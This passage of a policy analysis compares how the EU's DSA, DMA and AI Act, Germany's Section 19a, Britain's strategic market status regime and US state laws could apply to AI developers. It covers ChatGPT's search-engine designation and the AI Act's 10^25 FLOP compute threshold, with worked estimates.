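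The Commission could also update the annex without changing the list of core platform services. The revised annex could, for example, count every business from which an assistant buys something for a user as a business user. That would make the business-user threshold a better measure of whether businesses need the assistant to reach customers. A revision takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects within two months.

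### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

ChatGPT's user numbers have already brought it into the top tier of the Digital Services Act (DSA), which has no three-year condition. OpenAI disclosed 120.4 million users in October 2025, and the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026.

In those ten months the Commission had to work out whether a chatbot fitted any of the DSA's categories. The DSA's definition of a search engine is almost the same as the DMA's, but it requires the service to be an "intermediary service" (EU Monitor, *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825*). An intermediary passes on or stores information that other people provide, whereas a chatbot writes its own answers. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that the Commission should look at what the service does for its users and treat a chatbot that combines information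 from websites into an answer as a search engine. The DMA requires only a "digital service", so the objection about intermediaries would not arise there.

The Commission called ChatGPT a hybrid service and counted it as a search engine because it responds to users' queries, including by searching the web, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A “Very Large Online Search Engine” In The EU* (2026). In Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, a Commission source similarly said that ChatGPT can send people to websites if they ask, but that the conclusion would have been different for an assistant built into a social network, as Grok is. An online platform, the DSA's other main category, stores information for its users and spreads it to the public, which a private conversation with a chatbot does not do. The platform label would also have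 benefited OpenAI because, as Stan (2026) points out in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, it came with a safe harbour, a rule that protects platforms from liability for illegal content their users post.

Commentators differ on how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Stan writes that it covers the information retrieval function but not the chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and they think OpenAI may also have to assess the risks of the chat function, as a system related to search. Either way, the extra duties apply from January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

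Some reports confused this process with gatekeeper designation. On 30 July 2026 a Commission spokesperson confirmed that ChatGPT and the gaming platform Roblox had reported user numbers above the threshold. *ChatGPT, Roblox set for the EU's strictest platform rules* (Stan, 2026) correctly reported this as a step under the DSA, but PinMeTo's *EU weighs ChatGPT as a Digital Markets Act gatekeeper* (2026) presented it as an assessment under the DMA. The mistake is easy to make because both laws use the figure of 45 million and the Commission enforces both.

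The DSA's threshold concerns only the number of users, which is one part of the DMA's test. The duties also differ, since the DSA does not require OpenAI to share data with rivals or open ChatGPT to their services. OpenAI can comply with it fully without making it easier for a competitor to win its customers.

The designation has no legal effect under the DMA, but it commits the Commission to the view that ChatGPT is a search engine under an almost identical definition. That would make it hard to take the opposite view under the DMA. Vermeulen and Lemoine conclude that gatekeeper designation "no longer looks far-fetched", though OpenAI would have to meet a more demanding test.

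### Enforce the rules, extend the list or wait

In its April 2026 review of the DMA, the Commission left the list of core platform services unchanged. Besides assessing whether certain AI services are virtual assistants, it promised to consider an investigation under Article 19, the procedure for adding services to the list. In June, *AI assistants face EU review for possible ‘gatekeeper’ designation* (Crofts, 2026) reported that large technology companies were giving the Commission figures on how many people use their AI assistants. The article named Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as companies with such assistants. The Commission has since made decisions on Android, Google's search data and cloud computing, but none settled which category an assistant belongs to.

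The review divided the responses to a consultation on AI into three groups. The smallest, which included gatekeepers and their allies, advised the Commission to wait, arguing that AI services are new and competition is strong. The OECD's figures on how quickly the leading models change support this argument, at least for models. ChatGPT's growth also supports it, because a company that was not a gatekeeper built a search service with 185.6 million users in the EU despite Google's position.

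The App Association's *Response to the Review of the Digital Markets Act* also argues that adding AI to the list would hurt small developers, because a gatekeeper might delay new features or charge more for its API. In 2024, for example, Apple postponed its AI features in the EU and blamed the DMA. But adding a category to the list creates no duties by itself, so a small developer would notice a difference only if its supplier became a gatekeeper and responded by offering less.

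The Commission said that parts of the AI industry have the same features as other digital markets, including economies of scale, network effects and the ability to connect many businesses with many users, so it did not accept that AI is too new for concern. It also said the technology is still maturing, which may explain why it did not propose a new category.

Many respondents wanted the Commission to enforce the existing rules strictly. Their best argument is that these rules can help rival assistants now, whatever category those assistants fall into. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, points out that assistants have to reach people through a phone's operating system, that two systems dominate the market, and that most people carry only one phone. Opening Android to rival assistants therefore helps all of them at once. Enforcement has also led to smaller changes, such as Microsoft making the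 Copilot key on Windows keyboards configurable so that users can open another company's AI service with it.

The European Parliament took a similar view in *Enforcement of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), a non-binding resolution of 30 April. The resolution calls on the Commission to address AI services in good time using its current powers, and advises against reopening the scope of the law unless enforcement gaps or major market changes clearly justify it. It describes AI tools as "new gateways to information, commerce and digital services" and gives as examples Google's AI Overviews and Gemini, Apple's Siri, Meta's AI in WhatsApp, Amazon's Rufus and Microsoft's Copilot, all of which belong to companies that are already gatekeepers. Strict enforcement can stop those companies from favouring their own assistants, but it places no obligations on OpenAI, whose assistant might become a gateway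 too.

The remaining camp wanted to extend the DMA, either with a new category for generative AI or with a wider definition of search engines. Yasar and colleagues gave a specific reason for adding AI, described in Tech Policy Press' *Will the EU Designate AI Under the Digital Markets Act*. Under Article 5(8), a gatekeeper may not make people sign up for one core platform service in order to use another, but it can make them sign up for an AI assistant that fits no core platform service category. If the Commission accepted that assistants such as Gemini are virtual assistants, Article 5(8) would cover them as soon as they passed the user thresholds, even before designation. The Commission could therefore solve much of the problem by interpretation, provided that the method of counting business users works.

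The case for a new category is strongest for models sold through APIs, because thousands of businesses could come to depend on one model and the present list does not cover such models well on any reading. Some supporters of a new category also wanted gatekeepers to share users' chat histories and model parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Sharing chat histories would make it easier for people to switch assistants. Sharing parameters is a much larger demand, because it would give competitors the product itself.

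Extending the list would also be slow. An Article 19 investigation takes about 18 months, and the Commission would then have to propose an amendment for the Parliament and the Council to adopt. The DMA itself took 21 months from proposal to adoption. If the Commission opened an investigation in January 2027 and the amendment took as long as the DMA did, the new category would be added around April 2030, and the first duties would apply in early 2031. Three member states can also request an investigation if they submit evidence, and the Commission then has four months to decide whether there are reasonable grounds to open one.

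## Germany's Section 19a: designation without numerical thresholds

Section 19a has no list of services and no user threshold, so the Bundeskartellamt does not have to decide which category an AI assistant belongs to. Once it finds that a company group has "paramount significance for competition across markets", the status covers all of the group's products, including any assistant.

Germany added Section 19a to its competition act in January 2021, almost two years before the DMA entered into force. Franck and Peitz (2021), in *Section 19a of the Reformed German Competition Act*, called it the functional equivalent of the proposed DMA and thought it came close to regulation of the digital platform industry.

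### The entry condition and the five factors

A company can receive the status only if it is active "to a significant extent" on multi-sided markets or networks. A multi-sided market brings together at least two groups of users, such as the drivers and passengers of a ride-hailing app, and each group benefits when the other grows. If a company meets this condition, the authority weighs five factors. Deceptive Patterns, a website about manipulative design, reprints them in English:

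- a dominant position on one or more markets;
- financial strength or access to other resources;
- vertical integration and activities on related markets;
- access to data relevant for competition;
- the importance of the company's activities for other firms' access to markets, and its resulting influence on their business.

The words "in particular" come before the list, so the authority can consider other factors. The statute does not specify how many factors a company must satisfy or how much each one counts. The list includes access to data. Its third factor is close to distribution integration, and its fifth is close to ecosystem dependency. User base is not on the list, so a large number of users matters only as evidence of something else, such as dominance.

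The Federal Court of Justice (BGH), which hears all appeals against Section 19a decisions, has clarified several of these terms. Apple argued that the section did not apply to it because it earns more than 80% of its revenue from hardware. The BGH's *Feststellung der überragenden marktübergreifenden Bedeutung für den Wettbewerb* (2025) rejected this argument because Apple's App Store and mobile operating systems connect app developers with users. It is enough for a platform to direct one group's attention to the other or make it technically possible for them to interact, even if it does not arrange sales between them.

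The court read two of the factors more narrowly. The first factor covers only dominance in the ordinary competition-law sense, so a strong position short of dominance does not count towards it. The fourth factor requires that a company be able, in practice and in law, to collect and use the data. Apple had complained that the authority counted data Apple could only potentially obtain. It said it cannot read much of what customers store on their devices or in encrypted form in iCloud, and that only 10% to 20% of customers agree to share device analytics. The court agreed that potential access is not enough but still upheld Apple's status.

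### From status to prohibition

To stop a designated company's practice, the Bundeskartellamt has to take a second decision under Section 19a(2). According to its *Proceeding against Microsoft*, the decision designating Microsoft did not assess any of the company's conduct. Heuking's *ARC Digitalisation Act*, a law firm's guide, lists the kinds of conduct the authority can prohibit, including self-preferencing and obstructing other firms that depend on the company to reach a market.

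Amazon's case illustrates the two stages, designation and then prohibition of a specific practice. The Bundeskartellamt announced Amazon's designation in July 2022. Wolters Kluwer's *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2025* reports that the authority objected in June 2025 to Amazon's control of the prices that independent sellers charge on its marketplace, and prohibited the practice on 5 February 2026, more than three and a half years after the designation.

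Many cases end without a prohibition because the company offers changes. The Bundeskartellamt says it has obtained improvements to Google's data processing and to Meta's Quest 2 headsets. Apple proposed changes to the consent screens that apps must show before tracking users, and in December 2025 the authority began asking app publishers and advertisers about them, according to SZA's *Major Developments in German Competition Law in the Second Half of 2025* (2026). None of these cases concerned an AI assistant.

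The DMA limits what Germany can demand of gatekeepers but allows some national rules that go further. Wolters Kluwer explains that Google's commitments in Germany were compatible with the DMA because they concerned services that the Commission had not designated, or went beyond Google's existing duties. The Commission has not designated Gemini either, so Germany could act against Google for favouring Gemini in some product without first settling whether Gemini is a virtual assistant.

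### The Microsoft decision

Of the five German designations, only Microsoft's was made after ChatGPT's release with AI as a stated reason. The Bundeskartellamt issued it on 27 September 2024, and the reasons it gave in *Microsoft also subject to extended abuse control pursuant to Section 19a GWB* (2024) match four of the five factors in Section 19a.

As evidence of dominance, the authority cited Windows, which has led the PC operating system market for many years. It also found that Microsoft has very strong positions in server operating systems and office software, and that Azure has a leading role in the cloud. On financial strength, it noted that Microsoft is one of the most valuable companies in the world and has used its money to build up businesses such as Xbox and LinkedIn.

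The authority paid the most attention to vertical integration and related markets. Microsoft sells a wide range of products that work together, which puts a competitor with a single product at a disadvantage. The authority's example was Teams, the video-conferencing and collaboration software, which quickly gained a strong position. The *Investigation Notice* from the British Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) quotes the German case summary's description of the products as "closely integrated in a technical sense". In *Response to the CMA's Invitation to Comment*, Kirkwood, Ganesh and colleagues emphasise another finding, that some Microsoft products require customers to have others. They conclude that this kind of power differs from dominance in a single market.

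The authority said that Microsoft's leading position extends to AI because Microsoft has put its Copilot assistant into many of its products and can use its strength in the cloud to form partnerships with AI developers such as OpenAI. Microsoft can sell OpenAI's models through Azure and build them into its own software. A year earlier, the Bundeskartellamt had found that merger control did not apply to the partnership with OpenAI, partly because OpenAI had done little business in Germany before 2023, according to LexBlog. Under Section 19a, the same partnership could count as evidence of Microsoft's strength, even though Microsoft had not taken over OpenAI.

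On the fifth factor, the authority found that developers of business software have to make their products compatible with Microsoft's and follow its conditions. Microsoft often competes with these developers. According to the case summary, its influence also extends to game developers.

The authority gave no reasons related to data in its announcement. Kirkwood and colleagues argue that Microsoft's data deserves more attention because it shows how organisations work across documents, logins, security and devices. They think this could give Copilot an advantage that rivals could not match even with an equally good model.

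The evidence on Copilot is weaker than the authority implies. Microsoft reported 20 million Copilot subscribers in early 2026, about 5% of its 400 million Microsoft 365 customers. Kirkwood and colleagues also cite reports that fewer than 3% of paying users actively use it, and they regard entrenchment as a risk to monitor that has not yet materialised. Under the DMA, low use helped Microsoft's Edge browser avoid designation. Copilot's low use makes little difference in Germany, because the finding concerns the whole group, and Windows, Office and Azure alone would probably have justified it.

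This breadth was the main practical gain. When the Bundeskartellamt designated Microsoft, the DMA covered only Windows and LinkedIn among Microsoft's services, and the authority's president, Andreas Mundt, said Germany could now stop practices that the DMA did not cover. The Commission has since added Azure, but not Office. The German status covers Microsoft and its subsidiaries, so the authority can act on how Microsoft sells OpenAI's models but not on how OpenAI sells them itself.

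### The other four groups

The Bundeskartellamt designated four groups before Microsoft. A designation expires five years after the decision becomes final, so a company that challenges it in court and loses stays designated for longer.

| Group | Announcement | Court challenge | Approximate end of the five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 5 January 2022 | No ruling | Early 2027 |
| Meta | 4 May 2022 | No ruling | Mid-2027 |
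| Amazon | 6 July 2022 | Dismissed on 23 April 2024 | April 2029 |
| Apple | 5 April 2023 | Dismissed on 18 March 2025 | March 2030 |

Amazon argued, among other things, that the BGH should not be the first and only court to hear these cases, but the judges found that arrangement constitutional. Apple argued that the authority had not shown a concrete danger to competition, had questioned too few app developers and had asked them leading questions. It also called the section unconstitutionally vague and said it conflicted with the DMA and other EU law. The court dismissed Apple's appeal and saw no need to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice, although some academics had suggested that the German and EU rules might conflict, according to Bird & Bird's *German Federal Court of Justice Confirms Apple's Paramount Significance for Competition*.

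Apple also relied on changes it had made under the DMA after the German decision, such as allowing other app stores on iPhones. The BGH took these changes into account, because it judges such decisions on the facts at the time of its last hearing, but found that they did not make Apple's status unlawful. The General Court, by contrast, judged Facebook Marketplace on the facts on the day of the Commission's decision. An AI company that challenged a German decision would therefore be judged partly on later events, which would help it if a rival had since overtaken it and hurt it if it had kept growing.

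Alphabet's status is the first due to expire, and there was no public sign of a renewal by early December 2026. The authority was still using the status in November, when it was asking car makers and rival map providers whether Google's planned changes to its map services for cars went far enough (Hesse, 2026, *Bundeskartellamt prüft Googles Kartendienste für Autos*).

AI probably mattered little in the original decision on Google, which came ten months before ChatGPT's release. The Bundeskartellamt emphasised Google's access to data, its brand and its market value, and reasoned that Google can use the same data and resources to improve old services and develop new ones. That reasoning applies well to Gemini. A renewal would let the authority say how much Google's position in AI adds to its power, or whether competition from ChatGPT has weakened that power.

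### Would OpenAI or Anthropic qualify?

Neither company has the German status. The table applies the test to each of them on public evidence.

| Part of the test | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Significant activity on multi-sided markets | Met | Arguable |
| Dominance | Arguable | Unmet |
| Financial strength or other resources | Met | Met |
| Vertical integration and related markets | Arguable | Arguable |
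| Access to data | Met | Arguable |
| Importance for other firms' access to markets | Arguable | Unmet |

OpenAI probably meets the entry condition because ChatGPT sends people to websites and lets them use other companies' apps. The BGH interprets the condition to mean that directing attention is enough. Anthropic earns much of its money by selling its models to businesses, which is an ordinary sale between a supplier and a customer. Its Claude assistant can also work with other companies' software, but it is unclear whether that makes Anthropic active on multi-sided markets to a significant extent.

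Dominance depends on how the authority defines the market. German law presumes that a company is dominant once it has 40% of a market. ChatGPT might pass that level in a market for AI assistants alone, but not in one that also included search engines, where Google would be far ahead. The DMA's rebuttal procedure excludes arguments about market definition, but they are relevant to one of Section 19a's five factors. Anthropic has no comparable claim to lead a consumer market, and competition among models is too strong for it to look dominant in that market.

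The financial factor is easier to establish. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025 and OpenAI at more than twice that a month later. Neither came close to the finances of Apple, which in 2022 had a profit of almost $95 billion and more than $180 billion in liquid funds. But the statute also counts access to other resources, and both companies have raised very large sums. The authority treated Google's market value as evidence of financial power, so it could treat the two companies' valuations the same way.

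Both companies develop models, sell access to them and run an assistant, which is a form of vertical integration. Neither has a combination comparable to Microsoft's operating system, office software and cloud business. The case for designating OpenAI is somewhat stronger because it also runs a search service, and would strengthen further if people began using ChatGPT for most of their shopping or office work.

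The data factor depends on what data each company may use. OpenAI can train on the conversations of a very large number of consumers, unless they opt out. Both companies promise not to train on business customers' data by default. Under the BGH's interpretation, data that a company has agreed not to use should count for little. This weakens the case for designating Anthropic more than the case for designating OpenAI, because business customers matter more to Anthropic.

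Anthropic and OpenAI differ most clearly on the fifth factor. A software company that builds on Claude or on OpenAI's models can usually buy a comparable model from someone else. But a publisher or shop can reach ChatGPT's users through another assistant only if those users also use that assistant. Whether OpenAI already has real influence over publishers and shops depends on how many of their customers come through ChatGPT and could not be reached elsewhere.

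The Bundeskartellamt could make a reasonable case against OpenAI, but it would be harder than any it has made so far. Each of the five designated groups had a strong older business, such as Google's search engine or Apple's phones, and had expanded from it into other markets. For OpenAI, the authority would have to show that a company with one very popular product matters "across markets". Anthropic appears to fall well short of the test.

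The Bundeskartellamt has publicly raised concerns about both large technology companies and newer AI developers. In June 2025 it held a meeting of experts on AI and competition, who discussed the danger that a few big digital companies would control key stages of AI production, according to Noerr's *Private enforcement against digital companies in Germany on the rise* (2026). Noerr's *Germany's Federal Cartel Office gears up for the challenges* (2025) describes an October 2024 joint statement in which the G7 competition authorities, including Germany's, expressed concern about a few up-and-coming providers controlling AI markets while cooperating with the larger companies. Section 19a would let the Bundeskartellamt open a case against such a provider without waiting for three years of user figures.

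### Britain's strategic market status

Britain also relies on judgement, but it designates a company for a particular activity. Under a 2024 act, the CMA can give a company "strategic market status" in a digital activity linked to the United Kingdom if it has substantial and entrenched market power in that activity and a position of strategic significance. The only numerical condition, which Section 19a lacks, is a turnover above £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in Britain. An AI company with little revenue therefore cannot be designated, however high its valuation or however many people use its products.

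When Britain's CMA designated Google in general search in October 2025, it included AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results, and AI Mode, which answers queries in a conversation. It left out the Gemini assistant but said it would keep that under review. Mondaq notes that the CMA considered how closely each AI product was integrated into Google's search services. Germany's competition authority does not have to distinguish between AI products in this way, since Alphabet's status covers Gemini wherever Google puts it.

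The CMA now faces the same problem with Microsoft. On 14 May 2026 it opened an investigation into Microsoft's business software, and it plans to treat Windows, Windows Server, Office, databases and security products as one activity. The investigation already covers Copilot's features within Office, and the CMA is examining whether to include AI assistants in the other four areas too, because Microsoft's AI products "span every layer of the technology stack". It cites the German decision as evidence that Microsoft both sets the conditions for other developers and competes with them.

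Kirkwood and colleagues support the investigation but suggest that the CMA could designate each of the five activities separately. They worry that a single designation could hide differences in competition between, for example, databases and office software. They think the German decision avoids this problem because it applies across markets but still lets the authority deal with each product separately.

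Britain's CMA must normally decide within nine months, which for Microsoft means by 13 February 2027, but can extend this by up to three months for special reasons. As in Germany, conduct rules come in separate decisions, so Kirkwood and colleagues want the CMA to start preparing them during the investigation.

### What judgement costs

Section 19a(1) sets no deadline for a designation. The Bundeskartellamt announced its first about a year after the law took effect and had made five by September 2024. The Commission, which uses numerical thresholds, designated six companies in a single round in September 2023. Germany's slower pace matters less for companies like Microsoft, whose positions have lasted for decades, than for an AI developer whose position might change within months.

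Most of the delay comes in the second stage. Google has had its status since January 2022, and almost five years later the authority is still testing whether changes to Google's car maps will be enough. The DMA's duties, by contrast, apply six months after designation without a separate case about each practice. The next reform of the competition act aims partly to speed up German proceedings, according to Noerr's *12th Amendment to the German Competition Act* (2026), which describes a government draft from June.

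Court review has been fairly quick compared with review under the DMA. The BGH ruled on Amazon in 21 months and on Apple in just under two years, while ByteDance has been challenging its DMA designation since 2023 and is still waiting for a final ruling. But a company that loses at the BGH cannot appeal to another German court to correct a mistake.

The lack of legal certainty is a more serious weakness. A company can check its figures against the DMA's thresholds and prepare for the duties, but under Section 19a it cannot know in advance how the authority will weigh the five factors. For OpenAI, several of these factors are arguable at once. The BGH's rulings have made the terms more precise, but they all concern some of the world's largest companies, so they give little guidance on where the lower limit lies.

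The authority also chooses which companies to examine. ByteDance and Booking are gatekeepers under the DMA, but neither was among the five groups Germany had designated by September 2024. That may reflect sensible priorities, since both have narrower businesses than Microsoft or Google, but no threshold requires the authority to treat similar companies alike or to explain why it has left one out. A government could more easily protect a domestic AI company, or put pressure on a foreign one, under this test than under a numerical one.

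Several features reduce that risk. The authority must give reasons that a court can review, the status expires after five years, and a company designated by mistake has no new duties until the authority takes a second decision. But the company still faces the possibility of that decision, and would then bear the burden of justifying its conduct. Five years is also a long time in AI, and an appeal can make it longer. Apple's status will last almost seven years from announcement to expiry, while ChatGPT has existed for only four.

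## The AI Act's test for models with systemic risk

The AI Act's stricter tier applies to individual models, whereas Germany's Section 19a covers everything a company group does. A model usually enters the tier solely because of the amount of computation used to train it. Its provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure, in addition to following the documentation and copyright rules for all general-purpose models.

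### How a model enters the tier

Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It also qualifies if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. In principle, regulators would measure capabilities with technical tools such as benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) left the choice of those tools to later legislation. For now, providers rely on the presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

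Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. Providers usually learn this in advance. Because they reserve chips months ahead, the Commission expects them to estimate the total computing power before the large pre-training run, in which a model acquires its general abilities from a huge amount of data. The provider reports the estimate to two significant figures and explains how it was made. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep tracking its use of computing power, because later training counts too.

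A provider can argue in its notification that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. The most promising argument is that the model is less capable than the most advanced models, which the provider can support with actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards remove the risk, because providers of models with systemic risk must maintain those safeguards anyway.

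The Commission says it will ask whether a provider's arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question, which is the DMA's wording. If the courts read the phrase as they did in TikTok's case, the provider will need arguments with "a high degree of plausibility". Unlike a gatekeeper, which has six months to comply, the provider has the extra duties as soon as its model passes the threshold, even while the Commission considers its arguments. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer.

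The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, and the Commission expects this standard to rise as models improve. The compute threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP until the Commission changes it. A growing number of models will therefore pass the threshold while being far less capable than the most advanced ones, and their providers will have a good case for an exemption. The Commission can withdraw an exemption if the facts change.

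The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises it. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the number of users. Starting six months after designation, the provider can request a reassessment if it has new reasons. Article 52 gives no such right to a provider whose model qualified by meeting the compute threshold, even if rivals have since overtaken the model.

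The Commission can change the threshold and add benchmarks through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block. It has no such power over the DMA's thresholds. Göhsl (2025), in *Future proofing the DMA for Agentic AI*, argues that AI shopping agents offered as separate products fit none of the DMA's categories. He suggests letting the Commission add new services to the list by delegated act, modelled on the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems. Because the Commission can change the AI Act's threshold, a developer planning next year's training run cannot be sure which threshold will apply. The Commission had not changed it by 27 July 2026, the date of the consolidated text on the AI Act Service Desk.

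### Counting the operations

A provider must generally count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. The Commission's guidelines give examples of computation that counts and computation that does not.

| Counts towards the total | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the model's parameters | Evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour |
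| Generating private synthetic data, including samples that the developer throws away | Generating synthetic data that anyone can access |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into the new one | Training a "parent" model from which the new one learns by distillation, that is, by imitating its output |
| | Failed experiments, and research that only teaches the developer's staff how to train better |

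Excluding parent models from the compute count matters most, because a small model can learn a great deal from a large one while its own training compute stays under the threshold.

The Commission accepts two methods of estimating the total. One multiplies the number of chips (N), the time they run in seconds (L), the peak speed of each chip in operations per second (H) and the share of that speed they achieve on average (U):

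C = N × L × H × U

Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. The Commission's own examples put the peak speed of an H100 at 989 trillion operations per second and assume 50% utilisation. The total is then:

10,000 × 7,776,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.5 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

A 90-day training run on 10,000 chips, each averaging about 5 × 10^14 FLOP per second, would use almost four times the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and would pass it on the 24th day. About 2,600 of the same chips would reach the threshold in 90 days. That takes roughly 5.6 million chip-hours, which would cost about $11 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. A well-funded start-up can afford this long before it has any customers.

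The other method estimates training compute from the model's design. For standard large language models, the total is about 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. The factor of six comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to learn from it. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens comes to 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold. If the developer then used another 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP on fine-tuning and synthetic data, the total would exceed the threshold.

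Estimates need only be accurate to within 30%, so a reported figure of 9 × 10^24 could mean a true value anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 11.7 × 10^24. A model reported as below the threshold may therefore be above it.

### Whose model is it?

The provider is the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Selling access through an API counts as placing it on the market, and so does building the model into a chatbot or app. OpenAI therefore remains the provider of its models when Microsoft sells them through Azure. The AI Act sets no minimum number of customers.

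Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. In the example above, the company would have to run the same 10,000 chips for more than 30 days. If it does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the cut-off for modifying a systemic-risk model is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the modified one is presumed to be one too, and the new provider must notify the Commission.

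The Commission chose a relative limit because the same amount of extra training data takes more compute on a larger model. It concedes that few modifications currently reach the limit. A firm that fine-tunes another company's model for lawyers or doctors will almost never count as a provider of the modified model, however much its customers rely on it.

The Commission treats everything a developer builds on one of its own large pre-training runs as the same model, so several commercial releases can count as a single model with systemic risk. The compute for each new version adds to that model's total.

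### Which models pass, and who checks

Article 52 requires the Commission to ensure that a list of systemic-risk models is published and kept up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, which explains what changed in August 2026, refers to "providers of the most advanced models" without naming any. Outsiders can only estimate training compute, because leading developers rarely publish it. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 publicly announced models that it believed were trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI had all trained at least one. The number has very probably grown since, because developers can now reach the threshold cheaply.

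According to the Commission, most of the relevant providers have signed a voluntary code of practice that describes how to meet the duties. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed in the summer of 2025, while Meta refused and xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Its AI Office can now demand information, test a model, order a provider to reduce risks, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office prefers to start with informal technical talks and use its formal powers if those fail.

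The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Firms that build on a general-purpose model can report its provider for breaking the rules through a channel described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). They can use it to report missing documentation, but not a price rise or loss of access, because the AI Act does not regulate either.

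Staffing may limit what the AI Office can do. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect, about one for each model in Epoch AI's count from a year earlier. A threshold that covers many models of little concern therefore burdens the regulator as well as the companies.

The Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments that the EU adopted in July 2026, did not change this test. The consolidated text marks the amended passages, and none are in Article 51 or 52. The Omnibus did postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026).

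### Compute as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defence of compute thresholds. It relies on scaling laws, the finding that models tend to improve predictably as developers use more compute to train them. More capable models can do more harm if misused, and more people rely on them. A developer can also calculate compute cheaply and estimate it before training starts, and a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model. Because compute costs money, a high threshold also spares small companies.

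One proposal uses a compute threshold only to select which models regulators examine, on the view that compute cannot show how dangerous a model is. Closer tests of each model then determine which safeguards it needs. The AI Act largely follows this design, since exceeding the threshold leads to evaluations and a risk assessment.

The case for a compute test depended on how companies trained models in 2024, when pre-training used nearly all the compute. Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning used about 1% as much compute as pre-training in most cases, and 14% in the largest case they knew of. They recommended excluding fine-tuning because its compute was small and hard to track, and the evidence for scaling laws didn't cover it. They acknowledged that improvements after pre-training could be worth a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute.

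Developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. In July 2025 xAI wrote that it had run this stage for Grok 4 "at pretraining scale". Counting only pre-training would have left out roughly half of the model's training compute. The Commission's decision to include all stages of training therefore suits current methods better than the recommendation to count only pre-training.

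Counting every stage still misses some of what makes a model capable. Models now often work through a problem at length before they answer, which adds to what they can do but not to their total, because that computation takes place after training. Giving a model a web browser or letting it run code has the same effect. Annex XIII partly addresses this by letting the Commission consider a model's tools and degree of autonomy, but only if it investigates the model individually.

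Progress also gives reasons to both lower and raise the threshold. Better training methods produce the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. But training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, according to Heim and Koessler. If that continued, a model that matched the largest training run in one year would have about 6% of the largest run's compute two years later, and a fixed threshold would still treat it the same way. Regulators may also learn that models of a certain size are harmless, which would be another reason to raise the threshold.

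One alternative is to measure capability directly. A study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, written for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, proposes combining results from a diverse set of benchmarks into a simple measure of capability that regulators could use to identify the most advanced models. This is closer to the legal definition than compute is, and it would catch a highly capable model trained with little compute. However, benchmarks can only be run once a model exists, so they cannot replace the early warning that compute provides. It is sensible to keep compute as the trigger for notification and use benchmark results to settle doubtful cases, which the rebuttal procedure already allows.

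### Compute combined with revenue

California and New York add company size to the test. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. All must report serious safety incidents. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates' revenue, must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same two thresholds.

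At the rental price assumed above, 10^26 operations would cost about $112 million, so the compute threshold alone excludes most small firms. The revenue condition mainly benefits well-funded companies that sell little. A laboratory that had raised several billion dollars and had no product would avoid the heavier duties in both states, even if its model were the most capable in the world. Exempting such a laboratory makes sense if the aim is to limit paperwork, but it is a weakness in a safety law. The DMA avoids this problem by accepting market value as an alternative to turnover.

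Revenue is also a poor measure of market power, because a developer could earn $500 million from customers who could all switch to another model within a week. Adding revenue to the compute criterion would therefore not make the safety test suitable for identifying gatekeepers.

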